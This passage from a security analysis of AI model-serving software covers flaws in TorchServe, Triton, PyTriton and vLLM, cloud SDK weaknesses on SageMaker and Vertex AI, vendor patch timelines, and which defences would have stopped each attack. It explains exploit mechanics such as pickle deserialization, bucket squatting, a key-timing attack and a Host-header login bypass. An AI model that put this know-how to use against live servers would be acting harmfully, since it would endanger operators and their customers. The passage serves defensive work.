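Who has to do this depends on the arrangement. A cloud provider may offer a ready-made container for customers to run on machines they control. It may instead offer a managed endpoint, where the customer supplies a model and the provider runs the server, as Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) do. A vendor such as Red Hat may also sell a product that includes an open-source server.

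| Arrangement | Who prepares the fixed version | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made container | The cloud provider | The customer |
| Managed endpoint | The cloud provider | Usually the provider, but customers may have to update their own tools and models |
| Vendor product | The vendor | The customer |

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* apply the same division of responsibility to ready-made virtual machines. In October 2023, Google responded to a flaw in an image-processing library by updating the machine images it publishes, and told customers that they were responsible for moving to the new ones.

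### TorchServe in Amazon's and Google's containers

The ShellTorch attack on TorchServe worked only if the management port was open, and Amazon's and Google's containers opened it by default. Oligo Security reported that KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, did too.

AWS updated its containers on 12 September 2023, about two weeks after TorchServe 0.8.2 came out, but didn't publish a bulletin until 2 October. In it, AWS told customers to update if they ran a PyTorch container from before 11 September on EC2, EKS or ECS, its services for running virtual machines and containers. Running containers don't update themselves, so for 20 days a customer could have had the fix available without knowing it mattered.

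Amazon's bulletin lists both ShellTorch CVEs, but Amazon explains only that TorchServe used an old version of the SnakeYAML library. It doesn't mention the open port, and it tells customers only to upgrade to TorchServe 0.8.2, which left the handler route open. Amazon's new containers may also have closed the port, but Amazon doesn't tell customers to check.

In a more open advisory published a day later, Google admitted that its own containers had bound the management API to all interfaces. It told customers who ran them outside its managed service to upgrade to 0.8.2. It also told them to bind the API to 127.0.0.1 and restrict where models could come from, two steps that blocked the route the upgrade left open.

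Google had no patched containers yet and promised them by 13 October. Until then, customers had to edit the settings themselves. Rapid7 announced its ready-made attack on TorchServe on 13 October.

Google's explanation also wrongly stated that version 0.8.2 had changed the default address to 127.0.0.1. TorchServe's developers had changed the address separately, in their documentation and examples. A customer who relied on Google's explanation and only upgraded could have left the port open.

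### What "not affected" means

Amazon and Google both told customers of their managed endpoints that they were not affected. Google said this was because its managed service does not expose TorchServe's management API, while Amazon gave no reason. Oligo wrote more cautiously that both managed services had "compensating controls that reduce the exposure", but didn't describe them.

A managed endpoint can avoid an attack because it runs a fixed version, or because outsiders can't reach the vulnerable version it runs. Google's explanation describes the second case. Blocking outside access was enough to stop ShellTorch, since the attack starts at the management port, but it would not have stopped an attacker who already had access to the network behind Google's public frontend.

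SageMaker was probably in the same position in 2024, when Kroll found two more flaws in TorchServe. AWS again said that SageMaker customers were not affected. But it also listed ten containers with the patched version of TorchServe, five of them for SageMaker. SageMaker would not have needed new containers if it had never run the vulnerable version.

AWS invited customers to pick one of these containers by its tag, which suggests that customers choose the server version even on SageMaker, where AWS runs the machines. If so, an endpoint created with an older container may keep that container until the customer updates it.

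### Triton's SageMaker front end

According to Trail of Bits, the flaw that let a 3 MB request sent in tiny chunks crash Triton was also in Triton's front end for SageMaker. Trail of Bits published an attack on Triton's ordinary HTTP server but reported no test on SageMaker, so this doesn't establish that anyone could have crashed a SageMaker endpoint. Requests to an endpoint pass through Amazon's systems before they reach Triton. Only Amazon knows whether those systems combine the chunks into one block, which would make the attack fail.

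NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 25.07, but the fix may have been incomplete. In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23328 with a description that mentioned only crafted input. Snyk's *Out-of-bounds Write Affecting nvidia-pytriton package* (2025) places CVE-2025-23328 in the HTTP and SageMaker request handlers and attributes it to a request with a large number of chunks, which is very close to the attack Trail of Bits had described. Either version 25.07 missed a case or Snyk's analysts confused the two flaws. The first seems more likely because NVIDIA issued a new CVE number.

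The SageMaker front end is still in use, and NVIDIA closed a gap in the front end's login check as recently as version 26.07. NVIDIA releases a new Triton container every month, so customers who follow the releases can get fixes fairly quickly, but they may need to read more than the security notes. For example, NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.05* replaced pickle with JSON for messages between processes in the backend that runs vLLM. NVIDIA listed this under changes to that backend and included only updates to the Python client's dependencies under "Security".

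### PyTriton and its old copy of Triton

PyTriton is an NVIDIA package that lets a programmer serve a model from a short Python script. It includes its own copy of Triton, so updating Triton elsewhere on the machine doesn't update PyTriton's copy. Snyk lists every version of PyTriton as vulnerable to CVE-2025-23328 and gives no fixed version.

This was still the case in early 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pytriton* lists 0.7.0, from about August 2025, as the newest release, which includes Triton 2.51.0. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of server* matches Triton 2.54.0 to the January 2025 release, 25.01. Triton's minor version number rose by one each month at the time, so 2.51.0 dates from October 2024. Someone who installed the newest PyTriton would therefore have got Triton without any of the fixes for Wiz's chain or the 3 MB request.

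PyTriton 0.7.0 adds some protection around the old server. By default, clients need a token to register shared memory, load models or change the logging settings. This should stop an attacker without a token from carrying out the middle step of Wiz's chain. The token requirement doesn't cover the inference endpoint, so the oversized request should still work.

According to Snyk, an operator can replace the bundled copy of Triton with a patched one. This takes much more effort than updating a package, and many operators won't know they need to do it. Yet NVIDIA still listed PyTriton among Triton's features in August 2026. NVIDIA develops both programs, so it did not need another company's fix to update the bundled copy.

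### vLLM inside Red Hat's products

Red Hat treats flaws in vLLM as flaws in the three products that include it: AI Inference Server; Enterprise Linux AI, an operating system; and OpenShift AI, a platform for running models on Kubernetes. Red Hat also issued the CVE number for one vLLM flaw, a server-side request forgery (SSRF) in the functions that download media, which CIRCL lists in *CVE-2025-6242 (GCVE-0-2025-6242)*.

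Red Hat dates its security updates, so anyone can measure how long customers waited. These are the first updates listed for two versions of AI Inference Server, with the number of days since each flaw became public:

| vLLM flaw | Public | Update for 3.2 | Update for 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22807, auto_map code | 21 January 2026 | 27 February (37 days) | 25 June (155 days) |
| CVE-2026-22778, malicious video | 2 February 2026 | 27 February (25 days) | 25 June (143 days) |
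| CVE-2026-27893, trust setting fixed to "true" | 26 March 2026 | 20 May (55 days) | 17 April (22 days) |

NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) gives the first public date. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:3461* covers the February updates, *RHSA-2026:8747* covers the April update for AMD's GPUs, and *RHSA-2026:30089* covers the June updates. GCVE's *RHSA-2026:19724* (2026) is a copy of the notice for the May update.

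vLLM's developers had a fix by the time each flaw became public, so anyone who installed vLLM directly could have updated at once. Red Hat's customers waited at least three weeks in all three cases. Red Hat rated the video flaw critical but offered no workaround to use in the meantime. Three weeks may be reasonable for testing a product with many components. The February update alone lists 40 CVEs, most of them in software other than vLLM. But an attacker tried the LMDeploy flaw within days of its publication, and a customer of a packaged product can't easily move that fast.

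The two June dates are harder to interpret. Red Hat had already released 3.3.1 in April, so it's odd that a fix for a critical flaw from February appeared in 3.3.5. The earlier 3.3 releases may have contained an old copy of the video decoder, or Red Hat may have corrected its records late. Red Hat's entries in NVD's change history support the first explanation, because the only 3.3 builds they list as unaffected are from late June onward.

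The wait for a fix to CVE-2026-27893 also depended on the product and the hardware. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-27893 (GCVE-0-2026-27893)* (2026) lists the first fixed builds by product and hardware. The build numbers appear to be Unix timestamps (seconds since the start of 1970). The first fixed build of OpenShift AI 2.25 for NVIDIA GPUs is 1783998774, which would date it to 14 July 2026, 110 days after the flaw became public. On 27 July, the record still listed the AI Inference Server images for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Neuron chips as affected.

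Red Hat can also be faster. NVD published its entry for CVE-2026-41523, the flaw in which Python skips a check in optimized mode, on 22 June 2026. Red Hat had added updates for AI Inference Server 3.2 by 7 July, 15 days later.

A customer can't tell from the version number whether a Red Hat product has a particular fix. Red Hat called both its February and its May update "AI Inference Server 3.2.2 (CUDA)", so a customer running 3.2.2 may have the February build, which lacks the May fix. The reliable check is to compare the container's digest, a long identifier calculated from its contents, with the one in Red Hat's notice.

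Similar gaps can arise when an organisation runs vLLM for its own users. The Ohio Supercomputer Center responded to the video flaw by telling researchers to load version 0.14.1, in a notice titled *vLLM versions prior to 0.14.1 are deprecated*. The centre had installed the new version, but researchers whose scripts named an old one still had to change them.

### What customers of a managed endpoint still have to patch

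Customers of a managed endpoint normally prepare and upload models with the provider's software development kit (SDK), a library that they install on their own machines and have to update themselves. In 2026 researchers and cloud companies disclosed flaws in these libraries that could let attackers put malicious code on an endpoint even if the model server had no known flaw.

AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) describes two flaws in the SageMaker SDK. Its ModelBuilder component uses HMAC so that an endpoint can reject altered model files. But ModelBuilder stored the secret key in an environment variable, where anyone in the customer's account with permission to view the model's settings could read it. An attacker with the key could sign a malicious file. For models served by Triton, the attacker didn't need the key, because the code that loaded the files never checked whether they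 had been altered.

In both cases the attacker also needed permission to change the model's files, so the danger came mainly from insiders and stolen passwords. Amazon fixed the SDK on or before 14 May 2026. Customers also had to rebuild existing models, because a model built with the old version could still expose its key.

*Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Google's SDK that a stranger could exploit. Before deploying a model, the SDK uploads it to a storage folder called a bucket. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the SDK built a name from the project's identifier and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the identifier could create that bucket first. The SDK checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it.

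In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program replaced the uploaded model 1.4 seconds after it arrived. Google's service read the replacement about a second later. When the researchers deployed the model, the serving container deserialized the attacker's pickle and ran the code inside.

Google released fixes for the upload flaw on 31 March and 15 April 2026, and developers needed SDK version 1.148.0 to get both. Google had already fixed predictable bucket names in another part of Vertex AI in version 1.133.0, but as with vLLM's trust setting, the same mistake remained elsewhere. It announced that earlier flaw on 20 February and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Unit 42 reported the upload flaw 13 days later, having found it in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

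### What separates one customer from another

Unit 42's test also revealed part of a managed endpoint's internal setup, which outsiders rarely see. Code in the serving container requested credentials from the metadata service and received a token for an account called "custom-online-prediction". The account belongs to a tenant project, which Google owns and uses to run a customer's endpoints.

The researchers used the token to read files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its weights. They could also list the names of the customer's database tables and read logs containing the names of other workloads. An attacker who took over TorchServe or vLLM inside such a container would presumably have received the same token.

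Unit 42's test shows that one malicious model endangered a customer's other models. The title of its article refers to "cross-tenant" code execution, and the attacker worked from a separate Google Cloud project, but Unit 42 doesn't report reading an unrelated customer's model. The test doesn't show how well Google separates customers from one another.

Researchers had previously reached Google's infrastructure through an account with the same name. The Hacker News (2024) describes a poisoned model that opened a reverse shell on a Vertex AI endpoint. The researchers then used the account's permissions to list Kubernetes clusters and obtain credentials for them. Both fixes that Unit 42 describes in 2026 are in the SDK and do not change the account's permissions, so another way of running code in the container might still lead to the same access.

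Outsiders usually can't tell which version of a model server a managed endpoint runs. As of 30 October 2026, Google's bulletins for the platform covered TorchServe but not Triton or vLLM. Google may not have used the vulnerable versions of Triton and vLLM, may have patched them without announcing it, or may have relied on controls in front of them.

Amazon's bulletins can leave the same doubt. AWS's *CVE-2026-85228* (2026) concerns Deep Java Library, Amazon's own framework for running models from Java programs. The library calculated the size of a client's tensor as a 32-bit number, which can't hold large values. A client could declare a tensor of 1,073,741,825 four-byte numbers, for example, and the size would wrap around almost to zero:

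True size = 1,073,741,825 × 4 = 4,294,967,300 bytes

Size after wrapping = 4,294,967,300 − 2³² = 4 bytes

A four-byte upload would pass the size check, and a later operation could read far past the end of the upload into memory that might hold other data. Amazon's bulletin told users to upgrade to version 0.37.0. Unlike Amazon's TorchServe bulletins, it doesn't mention SageMaker, so customers whose endpoints use the library can't tell from it whether Amazon has already acted.

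Google has disclosed one fault in a managed service that did send data to the wrong recipients. In a separate list of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, for generative AI on Vertex AI, the company says it discovered on 23 September 2025 that a limited number of responses from certain third-party models had been misrouted. The fault affected streaming requests, in which the reply arrives piece by piece. Google attributed it to a technical issue in the Vertex AI API and said its own models, such as Gemini, were not affected. It had resolved the fault by the time it published the bulletin on 21 October.

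## What the cases share, and which defences would have stopped them

Installing updates within days of their release would have stopped seven of the 13 attacks in the table below, more than any other defence. One attack would have succeeded despite all seven defences.

"Stops" means the defence alone would have prevented the attack, "limits" means it would have closed one route or reduced the damage, and a dash means it would have had no effect. Nobody has tested most of these combinations, so the entries are judgements based on how each attack worked.

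| Attack | Listening only on the local machine | Login on management functions | Firewall around internal ports | Limits on outbound traffic | Safe serialization | Only vetted models | Prompt patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe, open management port | Stops | Stops | Stops | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits |
| Triton, log file | – | Stops | – | Limits | – | – | Stops |
| Triton, shared memory chain | – | Stops | – | Limits | – | – | Stops |
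| Triton, 3 MB request | – | – | – | – | – | – | Stops |
| Llama Stack, pickle | Stops | – | Stops | Limits | Stops | – | Stops |
| vLLM with Mooncake, and LMCache, pickle | Unusable | – | Limits | Limits | Stops | – | Limits |
| vLLM V0 on several machines, pickle | – | – | – | Limits | Stops | – | Limits |
| SGLang, image-generation broker | Stops | – | Stops | Limits | Stops | – | Limits |
| llama.cpp, RPC server | Unusable | – | Limits | Limits | – | – | Stops |
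| vLLM, malicious video | – | – | – | Limits | – | – | Stops |
| vLLM, trust_remote_code bypasses | – | – | – | Limits | – | Stops | Limits |
| LMDeploy, image links | – | – | – | Limits | – | – | Stops |
| Cache timing between users | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

### The less obvious entries

Triton accepts management requests on the same port as inference requests, so an operator can't firewall that port without cutting off users. Requiring a login for the logging and shared memory functions would have stopped two of the Triton attacks, and so would a gateway that forwards only inference requests. Neither measure would reliably have stopped the 3 MB request, because an attacker could send it to the inference endpoint.

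"Unusable" marks software that is meant to connect different machines and so can't work if it listens only locally. A firewall only limits attacks on this software, because every machine it lets through can still carry them out. SGLang's broker didn't need outside connections, but SGLang ignored the setting that should have closed the port. In vLLM's V0 engine, the vulnerable machines make an outgoing connection to the primary, so neither listening only locally nor a port firewall would have protected them.

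Outsiders can also attack a service bound to localhost. Katz, Lumelsky and Kaplan (2024) warn in *Shelltorch Explained* that many developers wrongly believe this is impossible. The attacker who tested LMDeploy did it by making the server send requests to its own ports. However, LMDeploy's image loader can send only GET requests, and TorchServe registers models through POST requests, so that flaw could not have been used to register a model on a TorchServe server bound to localhost.

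Restrictions on outbound traffic would have limited 11 of the 13 attacks but stopped none. They can block a reverse shell and make it harder to send a stolen model elsewhere. They can also interrupt attacks that depend on a download, although attackers can often get around this, for example by putting a TorchServe archive in permitted storage or embedding a video in a request to vLLM.

Safe serialization would have stopped all four pickle attacks on internal sockets. In the TorchServe attack, it would have blocked only the YAML route, and the attacker could still have put commands in the handler. It was also not enough to protect vLLM's prompt embeddings, because an attacker could send harmful numbers even through PyTorch's restricted loading mode. PyTorch's developers call that mode secure "to our knowledge" but warn that it exposes more to attack than safetensors does.

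A rule to load only vetted models would have to be enforced differently in the two cases. For vLLM, it would have been enough for staff to check every model before loading it. In the TorchServe attack, the attacker supplied the model, so the server itself would have had to refuse to load models from addresses not on its list of allowed addresses.

A late or incomplete patch limits an attack but does not stop it. Orca published the SGLang flaw before a fix existed, and each repair of vLLM's trust setting left another bypass open. Updating vLLM does not protect against cache-timing attacks unless the operator also assigns salts.

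### Trust in the internal network

Most of the internal sockets had no login because their developers assumed that only trusted machines could reach them. According to PyTorch's security policy, anyone with access to the network can run code with the permissions of the account that runs a distributed PyTorch program. The project doesn't count this as a vulnerability, so this exposure has no CVE number, and an operator who looks only for known vulnerabilities won't find it.

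Company networks are often less private than assumed. *BADHOST* (2026), from OSTIF, which arranges security audits of open-source software, tells operators to treat an internal service as exposed if staff laptops, a VPN or a lab network can reach it.

vLLM's optional code interpreter can give outsiders a route from the public prompt into a supposedly private network. The interpreter is off by default. When enabled, it runs model-written Python in a container that may be able to reach the local network and cloud metadata services. vLLM's developers warn that someone who manipulates the model's input could use this to attack an exposed PyTorch service.

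### Convenient defaults and revealing errors

In several projects, the unsafe setting came from an example rather than the program itself. TorchServe's sample settings file opened its management port, SGLang's installation guide exposed the scheduler, and LMCache's Kubernetes example exposed its cache server. Developers therefore need to review their examples and containers as carefully as their code.

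Other open ports exposed some operators to risk without any benefit. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), vLLM opened its publishing socket on all interfaces in every multi-machine deployment, but used it only when tensor parallelism crossed machines.

Error messages in both Triton and vLLM gave attackers a value they could not have guessed. A server can avoid this if every endpoint sends the client a generic message with a reference number and keeps the details in the server's log.

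### Design choices, coding errors and inherited flaws

The cases differ in who could repair them. TorchServe and Triton run the code in a model by design. A patch that stopped this would remove a feature, so the useful changes are safer defaults and limits on who may load a model.

Coding errors are easier to repair. Triton's developers moved a list from the stack to the heap, and the llama.cpp developers added a missing check. Neither change took anything away from legitimate users. But the same kind of error often turned up elsewhere in the program.

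When a model server inherits a flaw from a library, the library's project must fix it first, and then every program that includes the library must adopt the fix. This happened with SnakeYAML in TorchServe, FFmpeg in vLLM's copy of OpenCV, and the web framework Starlette. OSTIF describes the Starlette case as a "responsibility gap". If Starlette's maintainer had not fixed the flaw in the framework itself, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves. Operators must also rebuild containers that hold an old copy of the library, which a check of the host machine's installed packages won't reveal.

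### How quickly vendors responded

The table counts days from the first report to a public release. "Redesign" here includes replacing a message format as well as rebuilding a whole server.

| Flaw | First report | Release | Days | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe, downloads from any address | 23 July 2023 | 28 August 2023 | 36 | Warning |
| TorchServe, new models accepted without a login | 23 July 2023 | 18 July 2024 | 361 | Changed defaults |
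| TorchServe, YAML | 23 July 2023 | 28 August 2023 | 36 | Repaired function |
| Llama Stack, pickle | 29 September 2024 | 10 October 2024 | 11 | Redesign |
| Triton, Wiz's chain | 15 May 2025 | 4 August 2025 | 81 | Repaired functions |
| SGLang, broker | 4 February 2026 | By 7 April 2026 | At most 62 | Repaired function |
| SGLang, scheduler | 10 March 2026 | None by 15 May 2026 | More than 66 | None |

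Meta responded fastest, but it had to change only one internal connection in Llama Stack. Amazon and Meta also acted quickly on TorchServe, but their warning did not close the main attack route. Katz and colleagues noted in July 2024 that this route still worked unless the operator had set a list of permitted addresses.

Triton's 81-day wait probably reflects NVIDIA's release schedule more than the difficulty of the repair. The Zero Day Initiative reported the bugs from the Pwn2Own contest to NVIDIA separately: the leaking error message on 3 June, an out-of-bounds write on 27 June and an out-of-bounds read on 8 July. NVIDIA announced fixes for all three on 4 August, after waits of 27 to 62 days.

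Developers took much longer to make defaults safer than to fix the reported flaws. TorchServe's developers took almost a year to require a token and refuse new models by default. NVIDIA turned off Triton's client shared memory feature in release 26.04, about 11 months after Wiz's report. The delay may be because changing a default can break customers' existing setups. Safer defaults also protect against future flaws, though, not only the reported one.

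vLLM's developers took a different course with the pickle flaw in their V0 engine. They left it unrepaired because V1 had already replaced V0 by default, which was reasonable for most users.

Money and staff probably explain some of the differences. NVIDIA could assign engineers to audit Triton before a contest, while CERT/CC had to write its own patch for SGLang. OSTIF reports that Starlette's maintainer was handling many other security reports at the same time. For vLLM, the bug-reporting platform huntr lists a first reply within 13 days and a review within 21, but no time for a fix.

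### What vLLM's API key protects

vLLM's key works by checking how a request's path begins. An earlier edition of vLLM's security guide limited it to paths under /v1. The guide for vLLM 0.20.0 still listed /inference/v1/generate, which produces text, as unprotected. The key now covers that path too, along with those under /v2 and /cohere.

The list of unprotected control functions has also grown. The earlier guide listed three, for pausing, resuming and scaling the server. The current one lists nine, including one that changes the model's weights. Some may have existed before the developers documented them, so the longer list doesn't prove that the server became less safe. But an operator can't assume that the key protects a new function, and has to reread the list after an upgrade.

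The key also doesn't separate customers from administrators. For example, vLLM has an optional function for loading a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights that alters a model's behaviour. The function's path begins with /v1, so it requires the key, but any customer with the key can use it. vLLM's developers therefore tell operators to restrict it separately.

vLLM can also open a gRPC port, which has no login or encryption and uses the same network address as the HTTP server. An operator who opens the HTTP server to other machines opens this port too, much as SGLang's `--host` option exposed its scheduler. A stranger could use it to generate text, pause the engine or, in some setups, shut it down. vLLM starts this port only if the operator asks for it.

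#### Two ways around the key

Even on the protected paths, the key check in older versions was flawed. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59425* describes a timing attack on versions before 0.11.0rc2. vLLM compared the submitted key with the real one from left to right and stopped at the first wrong character, so a guess with more correct characters at the start took slightly longer to reject. An attacker could try every possible first character, keep the one that took longest to reject, and then do the same for the second character and the rest.

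For a 32-character key drawn from 64 possible characters, this changes the search enormously:

Guessing the whole key = 64³² ≈ 6 × 10⁵⁷ possibilities

Guessing one character at a time = 64 × 32 = 2,048 possibilities

The delay from one character is tiny compared with ordinary network variation, so the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times. This made the attack much harder in practice than a reader would expect from the second number.

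The login bypass that X41 found during its audit was far easier. Every web request contains a path and a Host header, which names the website the client wants. CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), a copy of vLLM's advisory, explains that the key check used a path that Starlette had rebuilt by joining the Host header to the original path and splitting the result. If the header contained a character such as a question mark, Starlette treated the real path as part of the query string. The key check then found no /v1 at the start of the rebuilt path and let the request through, while the router used the original path and ran the request.

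OSV gives this flaw a score of 9.1 and lists versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 as affected. CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency team, notes that servers behind a standards-compliant reverse proxy such as nginx were safe. For more than a year, the proxy that vLLM's developers recommend therefore protected servers much better than the API key did.

The fix seems to have taken about four months. The blog HackingPassion starts its timeline on 27 January 2026, and CERT.UG dates publication to 2 June. The blog is a weak source, but the advisory quotes code from version 0.14.0, which also dates from January.

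### What the guide asks of an operator

vLLM's developers tell operators to block every incoming connection except those to the API port. They give several reasons for leaving this to a firewall. PyTorch opens some of the ports, partly outside vLLM's control, and its developers omitted authorization for speed. vLLM's developers make a similar argument about Ray. Anyone with access to a Ray cluster can already run code on its machines, so hiding some credentials from the workers would not create a real barrier.

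Speed is a stronger reason to leave out encryption than to leave out a login. Encrypting every block of a KV cache adds work to each transfer, whereas two machines could check a shared secret once, when they connect. NVIDIA authenticates individual messages in TensorRT-LLM's executor, so some checks are evidently fast enough for a production engine. PyTorch's policy doesn't include a measurement of how much a login would slow the system down.

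Suppose a company serves a vision model to five client firms from two machines. To follow the guide, it would have to:

1. Put the machines on an isolated network and block outside access to their internal ports.
2. Run a reverse proxy that forwards only the paths clients need and adds its own login and request limits.
3. List the sites from which vLLM may download pictures, and turn off redirects.
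4. Run a separate copy of vLLM for each client firm if their data must stay apart.

The last step is expensive. If one copy of the model fills two GPUs, five separate copies need ten. A gateway that gives each firm its own cache salt is cheaper, but the developers state that salts "are not an isolation boundary".

Salts don't protect against every client mistake, either. A client can label a picture with an identifier so that vLLM can recognise it later without processing the file again. If two firms use the same identifier for different pictures, vLLM may answer the second firm's question from the first firm's picture. Someone who learned another firm's identifier could cause this mix-up deliberately. The guide makes clients responsible for choosing identifiers that nobody can guess, but a gateway could also keep each firm's identifiers separate.

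A company with network engineers can do all this. A small research group that starts vLLM with one command and sets an API key probably won't, and the option's name gives little hint of how much it leaves unprotected. Red Hat warns customers of its vLLM product that the key gives only "basic protection". People also keep reporting the gaps as vulnerabilities. In March 2026, huntr received at least two reports about the unprotected scaling function and closed them as duplicates.

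vLLM's developers have documented these limits unusually well, and a proxy is a normal part of a web service. They could still make the operator's job much easier by moving control functions to a separate port that listens only on the local machine. TorchServe had the separate port but opened it to everyone. vLLM puts users and administrators on the same one, so an ordinary firewall can't tell them apart.
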